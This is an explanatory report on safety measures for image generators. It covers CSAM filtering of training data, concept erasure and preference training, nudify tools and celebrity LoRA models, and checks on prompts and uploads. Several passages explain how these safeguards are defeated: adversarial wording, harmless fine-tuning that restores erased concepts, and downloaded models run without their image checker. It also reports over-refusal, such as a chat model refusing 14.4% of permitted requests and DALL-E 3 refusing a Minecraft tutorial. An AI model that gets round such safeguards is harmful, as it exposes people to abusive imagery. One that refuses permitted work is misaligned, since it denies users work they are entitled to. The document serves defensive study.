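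Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods to find child sexual abuse material in a LAION dataset. He described their order in an interview for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). He first took the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be explicit and ran them through PhotoDNA. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then used the embeddings of confirmed matches to find related pictures elsewhere in the dataset, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to run through PhotoDNA. He used a classifier from Thorn to find possible abuse images that were not on any list. Finally, he compared NCMEC's cryptographic hashes with those already stored in the dataset.

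The audit found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, so models trained earlier had probably learned from pictures he couldn't test. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times the number he had found.

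LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) compared the old dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian centre, plus others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. Because LAION matched cryptographic hashes, it could have missed resized copies of known pictures, and it could not have found pictures that weren't on the lists. It therefore went too far in calling the figure an upper bound and saying it refuted estimates of many thousands, since the figure limits only the number of exact copies of listed material. Thiel's higher estimate was a guess, though, and even five times his suspected count would be about one entry in 360,000.

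Cleaning a public dataset also risked giving people a directory of abuse material, because anyone could find the deleted links by comparing the old and new versions. LAION hid those links among tens of millions of other deletions. The standard version of Re-LAION-5B omitted about 65 million entries that had both a very high explicitness score and a suspicious caption. A stricter version omitted 176 million, or 3% of the original, to remove most adult content as well.

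LAION had filtered the original dataset too, using a classifier and keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords were poorly chosen, and said that checking images against child-protection groups' lists of known material during collection would have removed all of that material. LAION now recommends using such lists to anyone collecting images from the web.

It is hard to know how much these images affected Stable Diffusion. Thiel's report concluded that they probably had some influence, but not necessarily a large one beyond the model's ability to combine children with sexual activity. Thiel was more worried about repeated copies of an image, which could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. OpenAI's work on DALL-E 2 supports that worry. When the company gave an earlier model 50,000 prompts from its training data, a few hundred of the results were near-copies of training pictures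 that all had many near-duplicates in the dataset. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data. In the same test, a model trained on the remaining data produced no copies, and human judges slightly preferred its pictures.

### Finds in 2025 and 2026

In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (October 2025), the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and other harmful images of minors in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity detectors. More than 120 of the images showed known victims. The total is roughly one picture in a thousand, a far higher density than anyone found in LAION-5B. The centre looked only for material it already knew. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. The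 dataset had been available for download since 2019, so safety researchers may have had abuse images on their computers for years.

The largest reported find of child sexual abuse material in training data consisted mostly of false positives. Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models and flagged 1,098,047 of them in 2025. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society at first took the reports to be matches with known pictures of real victims. After human review, Amazon concluded that 4,376 of the flagged items were abuse material and 99.6% were false positives. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said the company had intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold".

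That threshold was sensible for cleaning data, since losing a million harmless pictures out of billions does almost no harm. But Amazon also reported every flagged item to NCMEC, and later had to retract 1,093,671 reports. A maker would do better to delete anything that loosely matches and, as far as the law allows, have someone check the matches before reporting them.

Outsiders can't inspect most other makers' training data. A lawsuit described in Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) alleges that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material. The allegation is unproven, and without access to xAI's data, nobody can check it the way Thiel checked LAION-5B.

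### Keeping children and adult content apart

Deleting abuse images is not enough, because generators recombine what they have learned. According to Thiel, the first versions of Stable Diffusion could produce such images because their training data included both pictures of children and adult sexual content. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit group, therefore recommend that makers remove pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations.

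A maker can remove either adult content or depictions of children from the training data. For a general-purpose generator, adult content is probably the better one to remove, because children appear in picture books, family scenes and school materials. A company that wants to offer adult content would have to remove depictions of children instead. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that works.

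Researchers began by comparing more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures. The best method found 94% of the pictures of children. If a dataset had 100 million such pictures, filtering with that method would still leave 6 million.

They then trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. For legal and ethical reasons they used a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination, a child wearing glasses, and had people judge the results. They measured difficulty by the number of prompts someone would need. If each prompt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

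1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 5 chance of success, it takes 14 attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3,000. A useful filter would have to lower the chance per attempt to roughly 1 in 1,000 or less. With the filtered models, at most 12 prompts were needed for a high probability of success, although the children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Fine-tuning removed most of even that protection.

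Glasses are easy to add to a face, so the stand-in doesn't show how many attempts the real combination would take. The 94% figure still applies, and it suggests that a maker can't reliably remove a subject as common as children. The experiment is less discouraging for hosted services, where each of those 12 attempts would also have to get past the request and output filters and could lead to the user losing their account.

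Removing children from the training data also had side effects. The filtered models were less likely to produce a playground when asked for one, and less likely to draw young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

### What filtering does to ordinary pictures

OpenAI had run into a similar problem in 2022, when it trained two versions of a smaller generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit and graphic material, but when asked for "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered version also drew some women. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

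The remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, and counting each dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every affected group by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the original dataset or the filtered one, and set

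weight = P(original | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier assigns a picture an 80% chance of coming from the original set, the picture gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would learn which broad groups had become rarer, rather than just reproduce the filter's rule.

With the new weights, the changes for "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% in either direction, which restored the balance in the captions. The retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. Weighting can't restore variety, however, because the model only sees the remaining pictures of women more often and learns nothing from the deleted ones. OpenAI loosened the filters for DALL-E 3, which enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against drawing women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

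Stability AI filtered much more aggressively for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It kept only pictures that scored below 0.1 for explicitness on LAION's classifier, where 1 means almost certainly explicit. Users soon complained that the model drew people with distorted bodies and limbs. Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the data. Within weeks it released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a cut-off of 0.98. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, so the filter may not explain every complaint. Many users stayed with version 1.5, which they had already downloaded.

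More moderate cut-offs remove less data. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used a cut-off of 0.2 when preparing data for a faster generator and kept over 90% of LAION-Pop, a smaller selection from LAION-5B.

### What filtered models can still draw

The most direct recent test, *No Safe Dose* (2026), trained generators from scratch on data with different shares of unsafe pictures and found that filtering barely affected quality. The model trained with 1.2% unsafe pictures scored 27.9 on FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), and the model trained with none scored 28.1. These results don't rule out anatomy problems like those of Stable Diffusion 2.0, because FID gives one figure for a whole collection of pictures and the filter removed only 1.2% of the data.

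The fully filtered models still made unsafe pictures, even after the researchers tightened their definition of "safe" until they had removed every picture that any of their automated judges flagged. When they replaced the training set with 1.5 million filtered pictures from the real web, 23.1% of the output in their test was unsafe. Recombination is a likely cause. The text encoder may be another, since developers usually take it from an existing model trained on data they did not filter.

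Filtering is still worth doing. It is the only safeguard that keeps a victim's pictures from becoming part of the model, so developers should remove known abuse images even if doing so doesn't change the output. Filtering can also reduce the number of explicit pictures the model generates when nobody asked for them. Deleting all sexually explicit pictures from the training data also removes intimate photos that people never agreed to share. Thiel found many of these in LAION-5B.

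But filtering has to happen before training, so a maker that discovers a gap later would have to clean the data again and retrain, which is slow. Most therefore try to alter the finished model first. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) also describes filtering as expensive at scale and difficult to extend to new or rare subjects.

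## Changing the model itself, and what happens once it can be downloaded

Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). The paper's method removed a subject from a finished model in 1,000 small training steps. A developer can also steer each picture away from unwanted subjects as it is generated, without changing the model, or train the model further on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable pictures.

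### Steering away from a subject

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, changed only the guidance calculation. Ordinary guidance runs the network twice at each step, with the prompt and without it. Safe Latent Diffusion runs it a third time with a fixed list of unwanted subjects, such as violence, nudity and cruelty, and subtracts the pull towards that list:

e = e(x) + w[e(x, prompt) − e(x) − m(e(x, unwanted) − e(x))]

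The program sets m separately for each number in the grid. It is meant to be zero wherever the prompt isn't moving the picture towards the unwanted list, so a landscape should come out almost unchanged. Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 with the prompt and 0.32 with the unwanted list. At w = 5, ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.70. With m = 1, the program gives 0.20 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.10.

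The correction can start a few steps into generation, once the image's layout has settled, so that only details change. It has four strength settings. The weakest removed small splashes of blood but not severe injuries. Where the original model would have drawn a nude, the medium setting tended to draw the person in a bikini, and the stronger settings in something closer to a dress.

To measure this, they built a test set called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which researchers still use. It contains 4,703 prompts that real people had written for Stable Diffusion, found by searching a public gallery for 26 terms in seven categories, from hate to illegal activity. An automated score rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a list of banned words would have let most of them through. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate pictures 39% of the time. The weakest setting cut that to 29%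 and the strongest to 9%. But the classifiers that judged the pictures also flagged about 9% of harmless ones, so much of what remained at the strongest setting may be false positives.

The method also reduced sexual pictures that nobody had asked for. When the researchers requested pictures of bodies from 50 countries, more than 75% of those for Japan contained nudity, compared with an average of 35%. With a strong setting, the share fell to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average.

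Running the network a third time increases the computing needed for each picture by roughly half. A hosted service can accept that increase. The method offers little protection for a downloadable model, because the correction is part of the program that runs the network, and the user controls that program.

### Erasing a subject

Gandikota and colleagues put a similar correction into the network's weights. They made a copy of the model and trained it so that, when given the name of the unwanted concept, its noise estimate matched this target:

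target = e(x) − h[e(x, concept) − e(x)]

Both estimates on the right come from the original model. The term in brackets is the change in the estimate when the prompt names the concept, and h sets how strongly to push against that change. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this term to make the concept more recognisable, whereas erasure subtracts one, so that prompting with the concept's name steers the model away from the concept.

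In the earlier example, the estimate was 0.20 without the name and 0.30 with it, so the target at h = 1 is 0.10. Guidance then amplifies the reversal. At w = 5, the original model would use 0.70, but the altered one uses 0.20 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.30, assuming training hasn't changed the estimate without a prompt.

The altered model should draw each picture x with a probability proportional to p(x) / p(concept given x)ʰ. A picture becomes rarer the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept.

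The developer supplies only the concept's name. Nobody has to collect examples of the forbidden material, because the copy being trained produces half-finished pictures and the original model supplies the targets. The developer also chooses which layers to change. Changing only the cross-attention layers, which connect the picture to the words of the prompt, works well for an artist's name. For nudity, the researchers changed the other layers instead, because many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it.

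On I2P, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and the altered model made 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose maker had filtered the training data, made 417. Raising h removed more nudity but damaged pictures of everyday objects:

| Strength h | Nudity removed | Fall in recognisable objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 1 to 10 removed about half of the nudity that was left, but did nearly five times as much damage. Some subjects were also hard to erase. After the researchers tried to erase "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures, and in some the model had mainly left out the crosses.

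*Obliviate* (2026) applied the same reversed guidance to newer generators that build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. Stronger settings again erased more but also lowered quality, and one model was much more sensitive than the others.

### Training on better and worse pictures

Chatbot developers often train a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, did this with pictures. A language model wrote thousands of prompts covering 723 harmful concepts, then rewrote each with the harmful part removed and as little else changed as possible. The generator drew both versions, and training favoured the safe picture even when the prompt was the unsafe one. For each pair, training reduces

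loss = −log σ(b[gain(safe) − gain(unsafe)])

The gain for a picture is the original model's noise-estimation error on it minus the new model's. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and b sets how sharply the loss responds. At the start both gains are zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the term inside σ to 2, the loss falls to about 0.13. Lowering the loss makes the model better at producing the safe picture and worse at producing the unsafe one. A second version of the loss uses the safe prompt, so the model keeps following harmless requests.

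On the researchers' own test prompts, the model produced unsafe pictures 7% of the time when the preferred answer was a matching safe picture, and 21% of the time when it was a plain black image. The matching picture probably works better because it differs from the unsafe one mainly in the harmful detail.

On I2P, the method cut unsafe pictures from 36% to 11%, compared with 19% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 25% for Gandikota's erasure. The ranking is less clear than it looks, because Safe Latent Diffusion had scored 19% at its medium setting in the original study and 9% at its strongest, and 11% is close to the rate at which these classifiers flag harmless pictures. The erasure method was also given only seven category names, because it broke down when the researchers gave it all 723 concepts. Covering that many concepts is probably the main advantage of training on pairs, but this training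 requires generating thousands of unsafe pictures, which rules it out for child abuse material.

### What remains after erasure

Later tests have been less favourable to erasure. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), an unaltered model drew the unwanted subject in 96.1% of pictures. Gandikota's method reduced this to 26.5%, and two others to 18.5% and 15.0%. Wording optimised to defeat the erasure raised the figure for Gandikota's method to 66.7%, while the best method stayed at 14.8% because its training had included such attacks.

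*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on 5,056 prompts about everyday objects. The erased object still appeared in about 23% to 35% of the pictures. Success at drawing other objects fell from 92% to between 53% and 68%, with the largest drops for objects most similar to the erased one. Erasing a general category often left its members in place, so a model without "vehicle" could still draw cars. Colours also moved to the wrong object, so after "couch" was erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

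Those were harmless objects. Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, compared 17 ways of removing nudity, using 200 prompts from I2P. They also tested how well each altered model followed detailed harmless prompts, such as one for a green banana and a brown dog. The methods removed between 32% and 100% of the nudity:

| Method | Nudity removed | Change on detailed harmless prompts |
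|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% |
| ResAlign, milder version | 100% | −2.8% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Gandikota's method | 93% | −10.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32% | −3.5% |

Koma and colleagues conclude that strong removal consistently damages other abilities, but in their results ACE and the milder ResAlign are exceptions. Even these scored 11% to 15% below the original model on harmless versions of the nudity prompts. For nudity, the nearest harmless subject is an ordinary picture of a person, so developers should check those pictures for damage. Damage may not show up in FID, the usual measure of picture quality. AdvUnlearn's FID was 18.5, close to the original model's 17.9, even though AdvUnlearn had lost more than a third of its ability to follow detailed prompts.

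Results also depend on the random noise from which each picture starts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) found that, with certain starting noise, an erased subject can reappear in response to an ordinary prompt. Anyone testing an altered model should therefore generate many pictures from each prompt.

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that erasure would work even against someone with the model's weights. That claim has failed. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) reports that traces of an erased subject usually remain in the network, which is why people can often recover it.

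Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, so the exact percentages may not apply to current generators, but the results still give little reason to rely on erasure alone. A method that removes 90% of the nudity leaves much less for a hosted service's output filter to catch, but a downloaded model may have no filter to catch the remaining 10%.

### How later training undoes the change

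Developers can also lose the safeguards by accident. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from a model and then fine-tuned it on four photos of a dog, as someone might do to get pictures of a pet. The photos contained no guns, but when Gandikota's method had been used for the erasure, fine-tuning raised the share of test pictures with guns from 2% to 24%.

Companies run the same risk when they adapt a model for a customer. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an operator who takes a model altered to avoid nudity and fine-tunes it on classical sculpture or beach photography. The paper found that safety often broke down after harmless fine-tuning, including in newer models, while the pictures still looked good, so an operator who checked only quality would not notice. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) found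 a similar effect in Flux, a newer open-weight model. After fine-tuning, 12 of 43 pictures previously labelled safe lost that label.

A company should therefore repeat its safety tests after every fine-tuning, even when the new pictures are harmless. If the safety training is in a separate file, *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) recommends removing that file before fine-tuning and putting it back afterwards.

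### Releasing the files

An image checker is a separate program from the model, so anyone who downloads the model can leave the checker out. The first Stable Diffusion came with one, and people soon switched it off.

Users can also extend the model with small add-ons. Most use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a correction to them. Suppose one layer holds a table W of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. The add-on stores a table B of 1,000 by 4 and a table A of 4 by 1,000, and the program uses W + B × A. The two small tables hold 8,000 numbers, less than 1% of the million needed to store every change separately. This makes add-ons quick to train and easy to share.

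Most add-ons teach a model something harmless, such as a drawing style. AlignGuard's safety training is also an add-on. But an add-on can also teach a model one person's face, so a developer gains little by keeping that person out of the training data or removing their name.

### Counting models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted such models in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). They first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Four in five were LoRA add-ons. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December.

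They then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, and judged from names and descriptions which ones depicted real people. About 2,080 did, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Of those 2,080, 96% depicted women. Not all the people were famous. One person in the Celebrity collection had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

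Making an add-on took as few as 20 photos, a good home computer and about 15 minutes. Of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded Celebrity models, half uploaded only one, while a single account uploaded 975. Other users tipped roughly $1,500 in total for the whole collection, so the tips can't have motivated many of the uploaders.

The study counted models, so it doesn't show how many abusive pictures people made with them. The researchers made no pictures, for ethical reasons, and some users surely wanted only ordinary portraits. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the Celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. The study also couldn't count models that people shared privately.

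### Nudify tools as a business

Users of a nudify tool upload a photo, and the operator runs the model for them. Operators rarely disclose which model they use. San Francisco's city attorney, who sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024, alleged that they relied on open-source generators that developers had trained further on pornography. Suitable models are easy to find. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman on a plainly worded request. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

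Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis audited the ten most popular nudifier sites by uploading an AI-made picture of a woman. Eight removed clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard was a box that users ticked to say they had consent. Nine of the ten sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries after an EU ban took effect on 2 December.

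Other nudify apps reach users through phone app stores, although Apple and Google prohibit them. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found 135 of them through test accounts set up for a 13-year-old boy. These apps had 5.5 billion downloads and had earned $3.9 billion. Those totals greatly overstate the trade in fake nudes, because they cover everything the apps do and some of the apps are probably general photo or video editors. A search earlier that year found 38 apps with 483 million downloads. The later download total is about eleven times higher, probably because it includes a few very popular apps.

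Some developers hide what an app is for. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that researchers traced to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. The apps looked like innocent tools in the store but showed a deepfake interface once installed. A store that reviews only an app's description and first screens would miss this, so reviewers need to install apps and test them with a photo of an invented person, as Shultz and Mantzarlis did.

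### What makers and hosts can do

Makers can release a model in stages, first to testers or through a hosted service and only later as files. This gives them time to find gaps before permanent copies exist, but it depends on testers not sharing any files they receive. Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to researchers first in August 2022, and a copy appeared on 4chan before the public release. Makers can also keep their best model hosted and release a weaker one. Black Forest Labs did that with Flux, but the weaker files were good enough to set off the rise in deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues measured. A maker therefore has to judge the released version by what people can do with it, even if it is much weaker than the hosted one.

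Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. Li and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of the network that control how words and regions of the picture affect each other. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves some heads almost unchanged, but if erasure has altered those heads, later training tends to return them to their original behaviour. The researchers therefore kept the 30 most stable heads fixed during erasure and changed other parts of the network. After fine-tuning on the dog photos, guns returned in 6% of pictures, compared with 34% for the same method with no heads fixed. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another hardening step, which developers can add to any erasure method.

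Removing a subject from a model is useful against accidents but much weaker against abuse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method of this kind, including theirs, gives a general guarantee against someone deliberately training the subject back in. A maker deciding whether to publish a model should assume that a determined user can restore the subject.

Hosts have more control over models than their rules sometimes suggest. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people on Hugging Face, although the site already banned content published without the consent of the people it showed. Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic models of children more actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models meant for child abuse material, and the researchers found no models there designed to make photorealistic pictures of children. For models of adults, Civitai's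 rules at the time applied more to the example pictures on a model's page than to the model itself, so an add-on could stay up if its examples were decent.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing new laws and demands from the payment companies it was negotiating with. Its card processor had decided to drop it over sexual content. Pressure from payment companies can work quickly on a site that needs card payments. It can also affect lawful material, since a payment company may object to all adult content and has no duty to weigh artistic value.

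Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, equal to about 15% of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The ban made most of these models harder to find, but its effect on abuse is unknown because other models may have moved to private groups and people kept the copies they had already downloaded.

App stores could do more because they control distribution and, usually, payment. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps, as Tate reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). However, the Tech Transparency Project found that apps already installed on its test phones kept working after the stores removed them.

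### Whether free tools make guardrails pointless

If unguarded generators are free to download, a company that guards its own might only be sending abusers elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how many of them go. If a service blocks B abusive attempts, and a share s of those users then get what they wanted from another tool, the guardrail prevents

B × (1 − s)

The guardrail is pointless only if s is close to 1. Nobody has measured s directly, and it probably varies widely with the kind of content.

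Many people who ask ChatGPT for a fake nude and are refused may go elsewhere, because they can find a site that undresses a photo for free, without installing anything. App stores, search engines and payment companies can probably prevent more of this abuse than further improvements to a mainstream generator's filter would, though the filter still stops people who wouldn't look for such a site.

Where no ready-made site exists, s should be lower. Someone who wants a series of realistic pictures of a particular person in a violent scene may have to install a generator, then find or train an add-on. Hawkins and colleagues show that this has become easy for people with some interest in the technology. But a person acting on impulse will often give up before finishing.

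When a generator produces sexual or violent pictures in response to an innocent request, the user never wanted them and won't look for them elsewhere, so every such picture that the maker prevents is a real gain.

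## Checking what the user asks for and uploads

A hosted service can refuse a request before generating anything. This saves computation. It also matters for material such as CSAM, which nobody should produce even if a later check would delete it. But early checks can only use the user's words and any uploaded file, which provide little evidence of what the output would be.

### Word lists and text classifiers

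The simplest check compares the prompt with a list of banned words and names. It costs almost nothing, and staff can add an entry within minutes, for example when someone asks not to be depicted. OpenAI still used such lists for its video app Sora in 2025, and adjusted them, along with its prompt filters and thresholds, after outside testers tried to get past them.

Lists of banned words miss reworded requests and requests in languages they don't cover. They also block harmless requests in which a banned word has another meaning, such as "photo shoot" or "chicken breast". They work best for names, which have fewer innocent meanings.

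A text classifier scores the whole prompt. In a simple version, it turns the prompt into an embedding and multiplies each number in it by a weight learned from labelled examples:

score = σ(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here c₁, c₂, … are the numbers in the embedding, w₁, w₂, … are the weights, b is a constant, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. Because "photo shoot" and "shoot a man" have different embeddings, they can get different scores. The classifier runs only once per request, so this check also takes little compute.

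Classifiers tend to be better at recognising a subject than at judging why the user wants it. In *OVERT*, a large test of wrongly refused requests, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that DALL-E 3 refused to illustrate a tutorial on blowing things up with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

### Language models that judge or rewrite

A language model can read a request alongside the company's policy and decide whether it is allowed. It can consider context, such as the fact that Minecraft is a game, and staff can change the rules by editing the policy text instead of retraining a classifier. The drawback is cost, since at 4 billion pictures a week, a check costing a hundredth of a cent would add $400,000 to the weekly bill.

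OpenAI seems to have moved toward checking requests with a language model during 2026. Its April *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers at the first stage, while the September card for Images 2.5 describes policy checks by a language model. On the same adversarial test, the share of prompts that led to a forbidden picture reaching the user fell from 1.64% to 1.09%. But OpenAI notes that the difference was not statistically significant, and the generator also changed, so the figures don't show that the new checks are better.

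A judge can also be too strict. In ChatGPT, the chat model that talks to the user can refuse a request before passing it to the image system. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers a test of what these refusals added to the dedicated filters, using material from outside testers:

| | Forbidden content let through | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
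| Filters and chat model refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |

The chat model blocked 16 more of every thousand forbidden requests, but also 85 more of every thousand permitted ones. The permitted requests in such a test are probably closer to breaking the rules than everyday requests are. Still, this looks like a poor tradeoff for a service whose users are mostly harmless.

A language model can also change a request instead of refusing it. ChatGPT rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3, partly to remove the names of public figures. The "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons about a request before drawing, is trained to turn hostile requests into safe ones. Before any blocking, 6.7% of hostile attempts in that mode produced a forbidden picture, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode.

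Rewriting a prompt suits a user who would be happy with a milder picture, but it can give an honest user the wrong picture without their knowing. Cheng and colleagues told a language model to reword harmless prompts that sounded risky while preserving their meaning. For prompts that mentioned illegal activities, the refusal rate of DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%. But human reviewers judged that only 44% of these rewritten prompts still meant the same thing, compared with 66% for prompts that touched on sex. A service that rewrites prompts should therefore show users what it changed.

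### Uploaded photos

A nudity classifier can reject a photo of someone who is already undressed, but it may also reject swimwear, statues and medical pictures. Its bigger weakness is that it misses most photos uploaded to make fake nudes, because the people in them are usually fully clothed. Catching these requires checking the photo and prompt together, as OpenAI does.

Services also estimate the age of people in uploaded photos, but the estimates are imprecise. If an estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, a service that treats everyone who appears to be under 18 as a child will mistake 37% of 17-year-olds for adults. Raising the cut-off to an apparent age of 25 reduces that to 0.4%, but the service will then treat 84% of 22-year-olds as children.

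These mistakes matter less if a low age estimate leads to stricter rules instead of a refusal. For example, when Sora 2's classifiers detected a possible minor in an upload, the app applied tighter thresholds to everything made from it. A 22-year-old mistaken for a minor could still make a birthday video, and would lose only content that a service wouldn't allow with a child.

Face recognition can protect well-known people. The service turns each face into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of people on its list. Lookalikes cause some false matches, and the check can't protect anyone who isn't on the list. Protecting private people this way would mean collecting their face data.

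Makers also disagree about which public figures' faces to block. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it replaced its blanket restrictions on public figures with an opt-out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. An opt-out leaves more room for political cartoons, but the people depicted have to know it exists and request it themselves. Makers generally haven't become stricter about political fakes either. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, retested six image generators in October for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, and found real improvement since the spring at only one company.

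### Consent in Sora 2

OpenAI gave Sora 2 a separate system for establishing consent. When the app launched in September 2025, it rejected all video uploads and any uploads of photorealistic people, and did not let users generate public figures from text. Real people could appear only through a "cameo", a recorded likeness they had chosen to add.

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes the system as of March 2026, by which time OpenAI had renamed cameos "characters". The person shown decided who could use their character and could withdraw permission at any time. They could see and delete any video that included it, even other people's unpublished drafts. They could also turn on stricter rules, for example against embarrassing situations or major changes to their appearance. These controls let someone agree to appear in a friend's videos without agreeing to every possible scene.

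This is much stronger evidence of consent than a user's claim. But people had to look at the drafts to catch a bad one, and withdrawing permission could not recall a copy someone had already downloaded.

OpenAI also loosened the original rule that month, letting users upload photos of family and friends if they declared that the people in them had agreed. By itself, the declaration offers little more protection than the tick-box on a nudify site. The protection came mainly from content rules, which were stricter for these uploads than for characters, and strictest for children and people who looked young. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April, about five weeks after the change, and published no figures on how often people made false declarations.

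### Harmless words and harmful pictures

All of the text checks share a weakness, which is that they have to predict from words alone whether the picture will be harmful. A description of an innocent scene can produce a picture that looks just like a forbidden one, and the same words produce different pictures from different starting noise.

Gemini's change of answer in the hijab tests that Bot Mutiny described is a mild example.

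OpenAI measured how much its prompt check missed in Images 2.0. It ran hostile prompts through the generator, had an automated grader pick out the forbidden pictures, and worked out which check would have stopped each one:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
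| Caught by the prompt check alone | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |

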